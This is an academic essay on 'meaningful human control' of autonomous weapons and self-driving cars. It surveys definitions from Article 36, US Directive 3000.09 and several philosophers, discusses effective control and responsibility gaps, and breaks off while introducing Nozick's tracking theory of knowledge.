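# Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems: What It Means, Whose Reasons Count, and Whether Law Can Require It

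## Where the idea came from and what a definition must explain

Meaningful human control is the idea that people, not machines, should remain in control of what an autonomous system does, in a way that leaves somebody morally responsible for it. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 in an argument about weapons. By May 2014 it was a major theme at the first United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other civilian machines, though agreement on its meaning has lagged behind its use.

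### Autonomy and the loop

An autonomous system, once somebody activates it, pursues a task without further human intervention in some of its functions. A ship's defensive gun, for example, may pick out and shoot down incoming missiles by itself while the crew still decides when to switch it on. In the debate on weapons, the functions at issue are selecting a target and attacking it, which the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) calls the "critical functions". An autonomous weapon, once activated, performs both without further human intervention, although people still program and launch it. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank, described the new element as the weapon's freedom after launch to select its own targets over a wide area.

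Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would rather stop trying to define the weapons and instead specify the human control over them.

Engineers and officers often describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human is *in* the loop when the system waits for that person to initiate each action. A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself but the person monitors it and can stop it. A human is *out of* the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. The US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, uses the first two categories. According to *Pentagon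 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and describes future systems in which AI will initiate actions and humans will monitor them.

Being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, and on Horowitz and Scharre's view it is not necessary either. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a CNAS working paper, they imagine someone in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop, since nothing happens without the button, but has no meaningful control because they have no idea what the weapon will hit or why. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down rockets and missiles too quickly for a human to approve each shot. The crews of these systems are only on the loop, but Horowitz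 and Scharre still count them as being in control because they set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and can turn it off.

### Three objections to autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to answer three objections, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* before giving their own definition. Their definition requires that a system respond to human moral reasons (tracking) and that its behaviour be traceable to a person who can answer for it (tracing).

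One objection to autonomous weapons concerns their competence. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to use force only when militarily necessary, and to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. Critics doubt that machines of the near future can make these judgments, and they expect more wrongful deaths if armies delegate the task. Because this objection rests on a prediction, better machines could weaken it.

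The objection of principle is that no machine should decide whether a human being lives or dies, however accurate it is, so better machines would not resolve it. The Holy See has taken this position, as did Thomas Nash, then director of the British campaign group Article 36, who said in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that giving a machine this power "crosses a fundamental moral line".

The remaining objection is that a system may cause a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. He began from the ordinary rule that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. This works well enough for a conventional machine. The manufacturer is responsible for harm if the machine departs from its specification,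 and the operator is responsible if the machine works as specified but is misused. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules by which it operates. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict its behaviour, so by the ordinary rule neither is responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can be held responsible in the traditional ways.

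Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, for reasons of its own rather than through a simple malfunction. He argued that nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous the system is, the less they determine its choices. The commander knowingly took a risk in sending the aircraft, but did not choose the target and could not have foreseen that the aircraft would choose it. Sparrow thought blaming the machine was meaningless, because a thing that cannot suffer cannot be punished. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he judged the use of such weapons unethical.

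Both arguments depend on how autonomous the machine is. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, suspect that much of the puzzle comes from treating a weapon sometimes as a tool and sometimes as an agent. If it is a tool, the person who uses it is responsible for that use, and military law already has rules for commanders who fail in their duties. This helps with careless launches, but it helps less when a careful commander launches a well-tested weapon that still kills the wrong people. Horowitz and Scharre point to a similar real case from early in the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

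Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state could close the gap by decree and name an officer to take the blame, but blaming an officer who didn't meet those conditions would be unfair, and courts would find it hard to enforce. The debate therefore turned to control, because holding someone responsible is no longer arbitrary if that person really does control the weapon.

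### Article 36 and the American directive

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper on British policy. A few weeks earlier, a government minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had taken a looser position in a 2011 doctrine note. It thought that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. *Killer Robots* argued that a promise of "human control" means almost nothing by itself, because someone always sets a few parameters of a mission, even for the most autonomous weapon imaginable. The group added "meaningful" to distinguish the control it wanted from that minimum.

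The group wanted meaningful human control over *individual attacks*, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group also rejected the idea, which it found in the doctrine note, that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a technical problem yet to be solved. It argued that no formula sets the point at which the harm becomes too great, so the law relies on the moral judgement of a person who is free to get it wrong.

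The United States had chosen different words five months earlier. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires designers to build weapons so that those who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Article 36 later accepted "appropriate" and "human judgement" as names for much the same concept, so the main difference is what each text applies the words to. Article 36 set a condition on every attack, whereas the directive requires that the system's design leave room for judgement, and the appropriate level may vary with the weapon and the situation. A separate clause requires those who use the weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

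The directive allows human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons built for lethal attack can also be developed and fielded, but two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development and again before fielding.

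The Department of Defense kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it reissued the directive in 2023. CNAS (2023) called the wording a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, and the Arms Control Association noted that the department had again left it unexplained. American officials have begun revising the directive again after President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post.

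### Two early attempts at a definition

Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a definition the phrase would become an empty platitude. They worked backwards from weapons that armies already use without controversy, on the principle that a definition which condemns all of these has missed whatever is new about autonomy. One proposal of 2014, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, fails this test. It demanded that a commander have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Nobody who fired a catapult had either. From present practice Horowitz and Scharre drew three components:

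- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have sufficient information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

The button-presser clearly fails the test, while the pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range passes, even though sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows. But the paper doesn't specify the level of command at which the conditions must be met. A general who sets the rules of engagement makes an informed, conscious decision, and so does the officer who orders a particular strike. If the general's decision is enough, a weapon could hunt for targets for weeks and still be under meaningful human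 control. The paper also leaves open whether the phrase names a new legal requirement or only a way of complying with existing ones. Its standard for information favours the second reading, since it requires only what an operator needs to act lawfully.

Roff and Moyes did specify the level at which humans must have control. Their paper was a briefing for diplomats at the Geneva talks of April 2016, and Moyes was managing partner of Article 36. They began with control over technology in general and named four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human action and the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They argued that armies and states must secure these before a war, in design and training, as well as during and after it.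 In combat, they wrote, human control must extend down to the tactical level, where commanders judge the legality of each attack, so a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

This rule is only as precise as the word "attack", and Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has fixed its limits. One attack can involve several strikes on several objects, but it is unclear how far apart these may be, or over how many hours. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will stretch the term until a single "attack" covers a whole region, and they want the requirement of control to prevent this. Yet that requirement is itself defined in terms of attacks, so each depends on the other. Nor do they say how much predictability, information or accountability is sufficient. They regard "meaningful" as a marker for work that governments still have to do, and expect the threshold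 to be a political choice. Oddly, the intervention they call for may come from "another system, process, or human", which leaves room for one machine to oversee another.

### Two cases

It helps to have something definite to try these definitions on, so here are two invented cases.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. A commander sends one to destroy enemy air-defence radars in a valley. Engineers have given it a library of radar signals, and the commander has chosen the search area and a limit of two hours. When the munition detects a matching signal, it dives at the source. An operator monitors it through a data link and can call off the attack. There is a village in the valley, and nobody at headquarters knows who will be standing near a radar when its crew switches it on. The operator is on the loop while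 the link works but out of the loop if the enemy jams it, even though the plan and the weapon are the same.

The other case is an invented one about a car that steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself while its owner sits at the wheel, supervises, and is supposed to take over when necessary. In a real crash in 2016, a driver died in a car in autonomous mode after the system mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. In the invented case, the owner had no part in the design and knows the system mostly from the manual and from months of uneventful driving. On the road ahead is a cyclist who has not agreed to any of this.

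A definition must explain who would have to control these machines. The engineers, the commander and the operator each influence what the munition does, but possibly none of them knows enough to answer for all of it. The car's owner is on the road but does not understand the software, and the manufacturer, which does, is not there.

It is also unclear whether they should control the machine, its critical functions, each attack, or the wider situation in which somebody decides to use it. Scholars also disagree about how close to the act the control must be. In the survey by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, one author finds NATO's procedures for planning and choosing targets sufficient, while others insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. For the munition, a decision at headquarters two hours before the dive would be enough on the first view, but on the second a person would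 have to decide as the dive begins.

A definition must also explain whose interests the control should serve. A munition that does exactly what its commander wants may still devastate a village, and a car that drives just as its owner likes may pass too close to a cyclist. The early definitions treat such people as facts an operator should know or as civilians the law protects. Neither Horowitz and Scharre nor Roff and Moyes settle whether these people must count for more than that for control to be meaningful.

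## Effective control and why it may not be enough

"Effective control" is one of the three components that Horowitz and Scharre drew from military practice, alongside informed decisions and enough information to act lawfully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that nobody may really be in control of a machine even if it reliably does what its user wants and the user can stop it when it doesn't. An engineer might wonder why the other two components are needed in such a case.

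### What effective control requires

A person has effective control over a system if they can, in practice, make it do what they want and correct or stop it. This doesn't depend on their reasons, or on whether what they want is decent or even sane, so a bank robber can have effective control of a getaway car. International lawyers use the same term for a state's hold over an armed group or a territory, which is a separate matter.

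A NATO research team divided human control of AI into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. With a little regrouping, effective control has five requirements:

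- a causal channel, so that something the person does changes what the system does, whether they move a joystick or type in a limit before launch
- information about the scene and the system that is good enough to predict what the system will do
- time to take the information in, decide and act before the harm occurs
- skill, which includes knowing when the system is likely to fail
- a working means of correction, such as a brake or an abort command

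A person loses effective control if any one of these conditions is missing. The owner of the self-driving car has a wheel, a brake, a view of the road and months of practice. If the software misclassifies a truck as sky one second before impact, the owner lacks only time, but still has no effective control over the crash. The operator of the loitering munition loses both the channel and the means of correction as soon as the enemy jams the data link.

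Supervision amounts to effective control only if the supervisor can step in and affect the outcome. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises other writers for conflating control and oversight, and finds in one earlier work an implicit distinction between control as direct human action and oversight as a wider supervisory role. A supervisor whose intervention would always come too late has oversight but not effective control.

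Horowitz and Scharre use the term more broadly. They hold that operators have effective control even over "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can recall after launch, because trained operators know how the weapon behaves in a given environment and what its limits are. These operators control the *use* of the weapon, in that they can choose the target or hold fire, but they can do nothing after release. So operators can have effective control when they commit a system to a task without having it from moment to moment while the system runs. Once the munition's link is jammed, only the first kind of control remains.

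### The argument that it falls short

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the phrase "meaningful human control" should capture three ideas, about presence, causation and law. Set out as premises, their argument runs as follows:

1. Meaningful human control is control of the kind that keeps some human morally responsible for what a system does.
2. A person can be in the loop and still be unable to influence the parts of the process that matter most morally, or have too little information or too few options to influence it properly.
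3. A person can make a substantial, intentional causal contribution to what the system does, and still lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances or any real grasp of what the system can do.
4. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, not just a causal link.
5. Therefore neither a place in the loop nor a causal contribution is enough for meaningful human control.

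The legal premise applies only to some forms of liability. Others, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple kind of causal control, and a causal link might be enough if society only wanted somebody to pay for the damage. The argument therefore assumes that moral blame is more like criminal guilt than like a duty to pay compensation. That assumption is plausible, and criminal law supports it but does not prove it.

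The premise about presence has wide support. Roff and Moyes treat a version of it as one of the policy's two starting points. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) observes that finding a place for a human in or on the loop gives some reassurance that people are ultimately accountable. He considers the loop a helpful concept for simpler, linear systems.

In the earlier example, for which Horowitz and Scharre cite the philosopher Peter Asaro, a person presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. This person clearly meets only the first of the five requirements, the causal channel. They could perhaps refuse to press, but would have no way of knowing when to refuse, so they lack effective control as well as meaningful control. The example therefore shows that having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, but leaves open whether meeting all five requirements would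 be.

Suppose the army improves the presser's position. An instructor explains that the light means a computer has matched a radar signal, and how often such matches are wrong. Engineers add a picture of the target, a minute to think and a switch that cancels the shot. Eventually the presser resembles Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, who can judge whether a particular shot is lawful and appropriate. Everything the army added is part of effective control, so perhaps "meaningful" just means "effective". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) comes close to this view when it says that the word stresses the effectiveness of control. But it counts control as truly meaningful only if people can also assign responsibility, which is the point in dispute.

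The argument needs a case in which all five requirements hold and still nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a basis for one in their discussion of free will. They work within compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought it was enough that an action came from the person's own desires and not from outside force. Later ones found this too generous, because somebody with a serious mental disorder may also act on their own desires. They added that the person must be capable of rational control, which means recognising reasons and acting on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a machine can likewise be under the *causal control* of a human mind without being under the *rational control* that grounds responsibility.

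In a hypothetical case, a skilled pilot is flying an armed drone by remote control when he has a first psychotic episode, which nobody could have foreseen. During the episode, he steers the drone exactly where he wants and fires, killing people. The data link, video feed and abort switch all work perfectly. The pilot has effective control, but it would be unfair to hold him, or anyone else, responsible for the deaths.

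This case shows that effective control is not sufficient, but it has little to do with autonomy, since the pilot could have done the same with a rifle. The loitering munition is a more useful case because nothing is wrong with the commander. He wants to destroy enemy radars, and he has excellent control over that while the link works. The munition recognises the right signals, stays inside the search area and obeys an order to abort. But the signal library and the operator's data link may not show who is standing beside the radar. A controller with a narrow aim needs little information to achieve it, but he is also responsible for outcomes he never considered. If a family dies next to the radar, the commander had control over the strike on the radar but not over the harm to the family, which mattered most.

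A defender of effective control can reply that the commander knew about the village and is to blame for launching at all. That may well be right, but he would then be responsible for taking a risk, regardless of how well he controlled the munition afterwards.

The table gives one case for each combination, with "effective" meaning effective from moment to moment.

| | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
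|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | A pilot of sound mind flies an armed drone by remote control and decides when to fire | The same pilot does so during an unforeseeable psychotic episode |
| **Not effective** | A driverless vehicle runs in lanes that keep it away from pedestrians and cyclists, and nobody steers it | A person presses a firing button by reflex whenever a light goes on |

On the 2018 account, a commander who knowingly misuses a weapon still has meaningful control of it, as the pilot of sound mind does, because a bad purpose does not remove it.

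### Control when nobody is steering

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suppose that a driverless vehicle can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, so planners give such vehicles separate lanes. The software is no better, but the situations it would handle badly no longer arise. They conclude that the vehicle may "arguably" remain under meaningful human control. On their view, a controller need not be close to the outcome in space or time, or be its immediate cause.

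The people in control would be those who understood the vehicle's limits and designed the road around them. They would lack that control if a cyclist could easily stray into one of the lanes, because the dangerous situation would remain and nobody would be in a position to respond to it.

Wood (2026) applies similar reasoning to weapons that humans can neither guide nor stop after launch. He argues that people can control such weapons by setting limits beforehand. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others concern the time and place of use, or the features that a target must have. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell a tank from a car, but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Its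 users must therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are very unlikely to be. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He thinks control over the policy loop is what matters.

Boardman and McNeish list conditions in which live supervision may fail: the enemy blocks communications, the response has to be too fast, there are too many systems to watch, or the information is too complex for a person to process. In those conditions only prior control is possible, and they add that it can be meaningful only if the planners have allowed for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that might come up.

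That condition is hard to meet in the valley. The search area and the two-hour limit keep the munition away from the next town, and the signal library keeps it from attacking a tractor. None of these limits concerns the people near the radar. The commander could add one that does, for example by excluding every part of the valley within a certain distance of a house. This would give the commander more control over the outcome without a better link to the machine.

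So meaningful control doesn't require moment-to-moment effective control, though it probably does require that someone have effective control at some stage. The road planners and Wood's soldiers do make the system behave as they want, only earlier, and Horowitz and Scharre would call this effective control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the same principle for weapons, but doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander can follow them all and still misjudge what the weapon can do.

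### Whether responsibility belongs in the concept

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would separate control from responsibility altogether. She argues that meaningful control must affect the system's behaviour, and she assesses the three elements that Article 36 proposed in 2013. In her view, the requirement for adequate information adds nothing because the law of war already includes it. Requiring a human to start each attack is a form of control, but it gives up the advantage of autonomy. Accountability is vital, but it becomes relevant after an attack and does not affect how the system performs.

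She illustrates this with an imagined Reaper drone. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operator for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone fires, although the operator has neither approved nor refused, and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, because developers had set the limits of the system's behaviour and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. The display also matters, because an operator who reads that the target is 95 per cent likely to be hostile may react differently from one who reads that there is a 5 per cent chance it is not.

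Trabucco is right that accountability alone does not change what a system does. Naming an officer who will answer for the loitering munition does not alter its flight path. But an effect on behaviour is too weak a test on its own. The developers, the planner, the designer of the display and whoever allowed the Reaper to fire without an answer all affected what it did. Deciding which of them had *meaningful* control requires a further standard, and Trabucco leaves the threshold open. Responsibility is the obvious candidate, and it matters before an attack too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain to know in advance that they will have to answer for the system, so that they are motivated to prevent harm.

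In earlier NATO work, Boardman and Butcher treated meaningful and effective human control as complementary. According to Boardman and McNeish's summary of that work, meaningful human control concerns meeting ethical and legal obligations, while effective human control concerns performance and military success. Boardman and Butcher included both aims in their definition of human control as "the ability to make timely, informed choices" that influence AI systems and enable the best possible operational outcomes.

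This is sound practical advice. A clear display and a working abort command help a commander hit the right target and spare the wrong one. The pairing also explains what is wrong with "nominal human control", a term from the Geneva talks for a person whom an organisation includes mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame. Such a person contributes to neither aim.

But the definition mentions only operational outcomes, the ones an army wants. A later NATO working description is broader, covering enabling a desired effect or preventing an undesired one, but it does not specify whose desires count. The commander and the villagers may want different things from the same flight. Effective and meaningful control can also conflict, since a defensive gun may need to respond faster than anyone can weigh a decision. Effective control usefully complements meaningful control, but operational success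 cannot show that anyone is able to answer for the other outcomes.

### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

In 2023 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, two philosophers at the University of Groningen, proposed moving the debate away from blame and towards risk. *Artificial agents* (2024), their restatement of the proposal, says that a responsibility gap exists exactly when an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet no human is to blame. They deny that such gaps exist, because either the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting, or a human is indirectly to blame because they could have prevented the harm earlier. On this view, a careful commander whose well-tested weapon kills the wrong people has either had an accident or made a mistake before the launch.

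Veluwenkamp and Hindriks worry about a *control gap*, which arises when an agent has causal control but falls short of the moral control that it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control, as they use the term, is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The munition has causal control over life and death in the valley but no moral control. They argue that humans have a duty to close this gap because it exposes people to unacceptable risks. They suggest four ways to do so: turning machines into moral agents, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control.

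This supports the argument against relying on effective control, since the danger lies in having causal power without being able to respond to moral reasons. The disagreement is about what meaningful control is for. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat it as one of several ways to reduce risk, so good enough safety engineering might make it unnecessary. They could say that engineers have closed the gap by keeping the vehicle in separate lanes. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, someone must also understand the arrangement and be able to answer for it.

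In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci had already criticised what they call "deflationism", the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. The paper distinguishes several forms of responsibility, each with its own gap. If that is correct, the other gaps remain even if no blame is missing. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* raises a different difficulty by asking how victims can make sense of what has happened to them, and a promise of lower risk in future doesn't help them much with that.

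Veluwenkamp has since refined the proposal. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) keeps the older concept but divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". There is still a strong case for attending to control gaps, because closing one can prevent a death that settling who is to blame would come too late to prevent. This does not make blame unimportant.

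### Weapons that learn

Each requirement of effective control comes in degrees, and the NATO team says the same of its six dimensions. This matters for weapons that learn. Miller (2025) describes systems that adjust their own internal states in response to their surroundings. Their programmers have not fixed all their responses in advance, so people find them harder to predict. This reduces effective control, but Miller argues that it need not eliminate it. The question is then whether the reduction is morally acceptable.

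Miller's answer depends on the circumstances. A weapon may be fairly predictable if it cannot learn during a mission. Its force, its range, the quality of its sensor data, and whether civilians are nearby also matter. More controversially, Miller includes what is at stake in the war, such as the survival of a country under invasion. High stakes may justify taking a larger risk, but they don't make the weapon easier to control.

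Miller notes that "meaningful" can mean either effective control or control that leads to morally correct action, or at least is held by a morally responsible person. He would still prohibit weapons with humans out of the loop, while allowing some that humans supervise. Wood permits out-of-the-loop weapons, but only by assuming that people keep ultimate control over the program, which rules out weapons that learn in the field.

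If meaningful control were defined by responsibility alone, a reckless launch would count as meaningful control, which is absurd. Miller holds that leaders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Yet they seem to be responsible *because* they gave up control. The most likely difference between these leaders and Wood's soldier is that the soldier can state beforehand what the weapon might attack and has reason to accept each possibility.

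If engineers let the loitering munition add new signals to its library during flight, the commander would still control the search area and the two-hour limit but could no longer list what the munition might dive at. If it learned only between flights, and engineers tested the new library before each launch, the commander could again list its possible targets.

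## Tracking: the system must respond to human moral reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control includes a condition called tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a commander who can list everything a munition might hit still needs to know whether it would hold back when there was good reason to. They based the condition on a theory of moral responsibility and a theory of knowledge.

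### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory of responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They are compatibilists who hold that responsibility requires *guidance control*. A person has guidance control of an action if and only if it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process in the person that actually produced the action, and it is the person's own only if they have taken responsibility for it.

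The reason for testing the process and not the person comes from a kind of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt devised. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. A demon, Jerry Garcia, also wants him to play, and will take over his mind if he shows any sign of stopping. Frank never does, so the demon never acts. Frank could not have stopped, even if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to pick up a guitar. Yet he seems to be playing freely, since the demon had no part in it. Fischer leaves the demon out, holds fixed the process that actually led Frank to play, and asks whether Frank would then have picked up the guitar if Hendrix had asked. If so, his playing was responsive to reasons.

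This helps when the theory is applied to machines. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still be responsive to reasons, if different reasons would have led to different behaviour.

"Moderately" marks a middle position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* explains. If responsibility required a response to every good reason, we could never blame people who knowingly do wrong, because they have ignored a good reason. If a response to any reason at all were enough, a person with an insane pattern of responses would qualify. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give Fischer and Ravizza's solution in two parts:

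- The mechanism must be *regularly receptive* to reasons. There must be possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to act differently, the same kind of mechanism is at work, and the person recognises the reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- It must be at least *weakly reactive* to reasons. There must be at least one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

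Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. They would have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. This pattern makes no sense, so Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the buyer isn't responsible for the purchase. Fischer and Ravizza set the lower standard for reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to any of them.

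An agoraphobic sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He is receptive but not reactive to reasons, because he recognises that he ought to go out but his phobia keeps him indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat him as a clear case of someone who lacks guidance control. Matilda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, goes on waltzing after hearing that her mother has been badly hurt, although she also knows what she ought to do. But she would stop dancing for $1,000, so she is able to act on reasons, and we can blame her for failing to act on this one.

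The agoraphobic may not be so clear a case of someone who fails to respond to reasons. If he would run out of a burning house, he recognises a reason and acts on it in one situation, which is all the definition requires. Alfred Mele used the case of an extreme agoraphobic to object to the theory, and Fischer has since argued that its fundamentals would survive without the claim that an agent who can act on one reason can act on any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paraphrase is stricter than the original, requiring that the agent recognise strong reasons and act on them in a "sufficiently broad range of circumstances". This version is clearly better for machines, because a car that brakes for one cyclist may still hit the next.

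### From persons to machines

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with what happens inside one person's mind. The extension to machines can be set out as an argument:

1. A person is morally responsible for an action only if it comes from a reasons-responsive mechanism that is the person's own.
2. The mechanism by which a person decides and acts need not lie wholly inside the brain.
3. An autonomous system can therefore be part of the mechanism by which a person acts.
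4. So a person is responsible for what they do through an autonomous system only if the whole mechanism, including the machine, responds to reasons.

Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele have challenged theories of this kind with cases of manipulation. If somebody secretly implants a perfectly reasons-responsive mechanism in another person, the victim may not be responsible for what follows. That would show that responsiveness isn't sufficient for responsibility, but the first premise is only that it is necessary. Drunk driving is a more direct problem, because a driver may be too drunk to respond to reasons and still be responsible for the crash. The premise therefore has to allow for earlier responsible choices, such as the choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the wider dispute about free will. They think guidance control is a promising starting point for an account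 of control over machines, whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility.

To support the second premise, they cite philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who describe the mind as "extended, embedded, and embodied". The argument requires only the weaker claim that the process leading to an action sometimes runs through an object outside the body. If someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin, the coin is part of how they reached the decision, whether or not it is part of their mind.

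But the coin example is also a problem for the conclusion, because the person who tossed the coin has to answer for the outcome even though the coin doesn't respond to reasons. Whether the mechanism was responsive depends on where it begins. If the person would have refused to toss a coin over somebody's life, the decision to toss may have been responsive even though the toss itself was not. In the same way, a commander's decision to launch the loitering munition may respond to reasons even if the weapon's dive at a radar two hours later does not.

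Fischer and Ravizza don't define where a mechanism begins and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they rely on examples and intuition to decide when two situations involve the same mechanism. Engineers can keep the software version fixed between tests, but they still have to decide whether the mechanism also includes the operator, the procedures and the road. A reasonable rule is to include whatever determines the answer to the morally important question. The commander decides whether to hunt for radars in the valley. If the data link is down, only the munition determines whether it dives at a particular radar while a family is standing beside it, so a test that ended at launch would leave out the part that matters most to the family.

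Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons can properly meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. She draws on Robert Brandom, for whom a responsible agent takes part in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons, and on Stephen Darwall, for whom obligations arise from the demands that people make on one another as equals. A machine turns inputs into outputs, but it can't make a commitment, defend it against a challenge or feel remorse. Battaglia concludes that humans must keep ultimate authority over life-and-death decisions, however advanced the technology becomes.

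This is a good argument against treating a machine as a responsible agent, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat it as part of the process by which a person acts, and a part of that process, such as the optic nerve, need not be able to give reasons. Her argument does show a limit, though. A machine "responds" to a reason only in the sense that its behaviour changes when certain facts change, and a person must first have recognised those facts as a reason. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, people supply the receptivity and the machine supplies much of the reactivity. If none of the engineers or planners considered that farm workers might shelter from the rain beside a radar truck, the munition may not react to their presence, even though a person on the spot could have recognised the reason at once.

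### Nozick's conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it takes for a machine to respond to a fact. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief and still does not know.

In one such case, you are watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. You go to make coffee, and when you come back Federer is serving for the match, so you turn off the television and conclude that he has won. But it had started to rain while you were away, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players, which Federer also won. Later the real match resumes and Federer wins it. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know that he had won.

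According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P if four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

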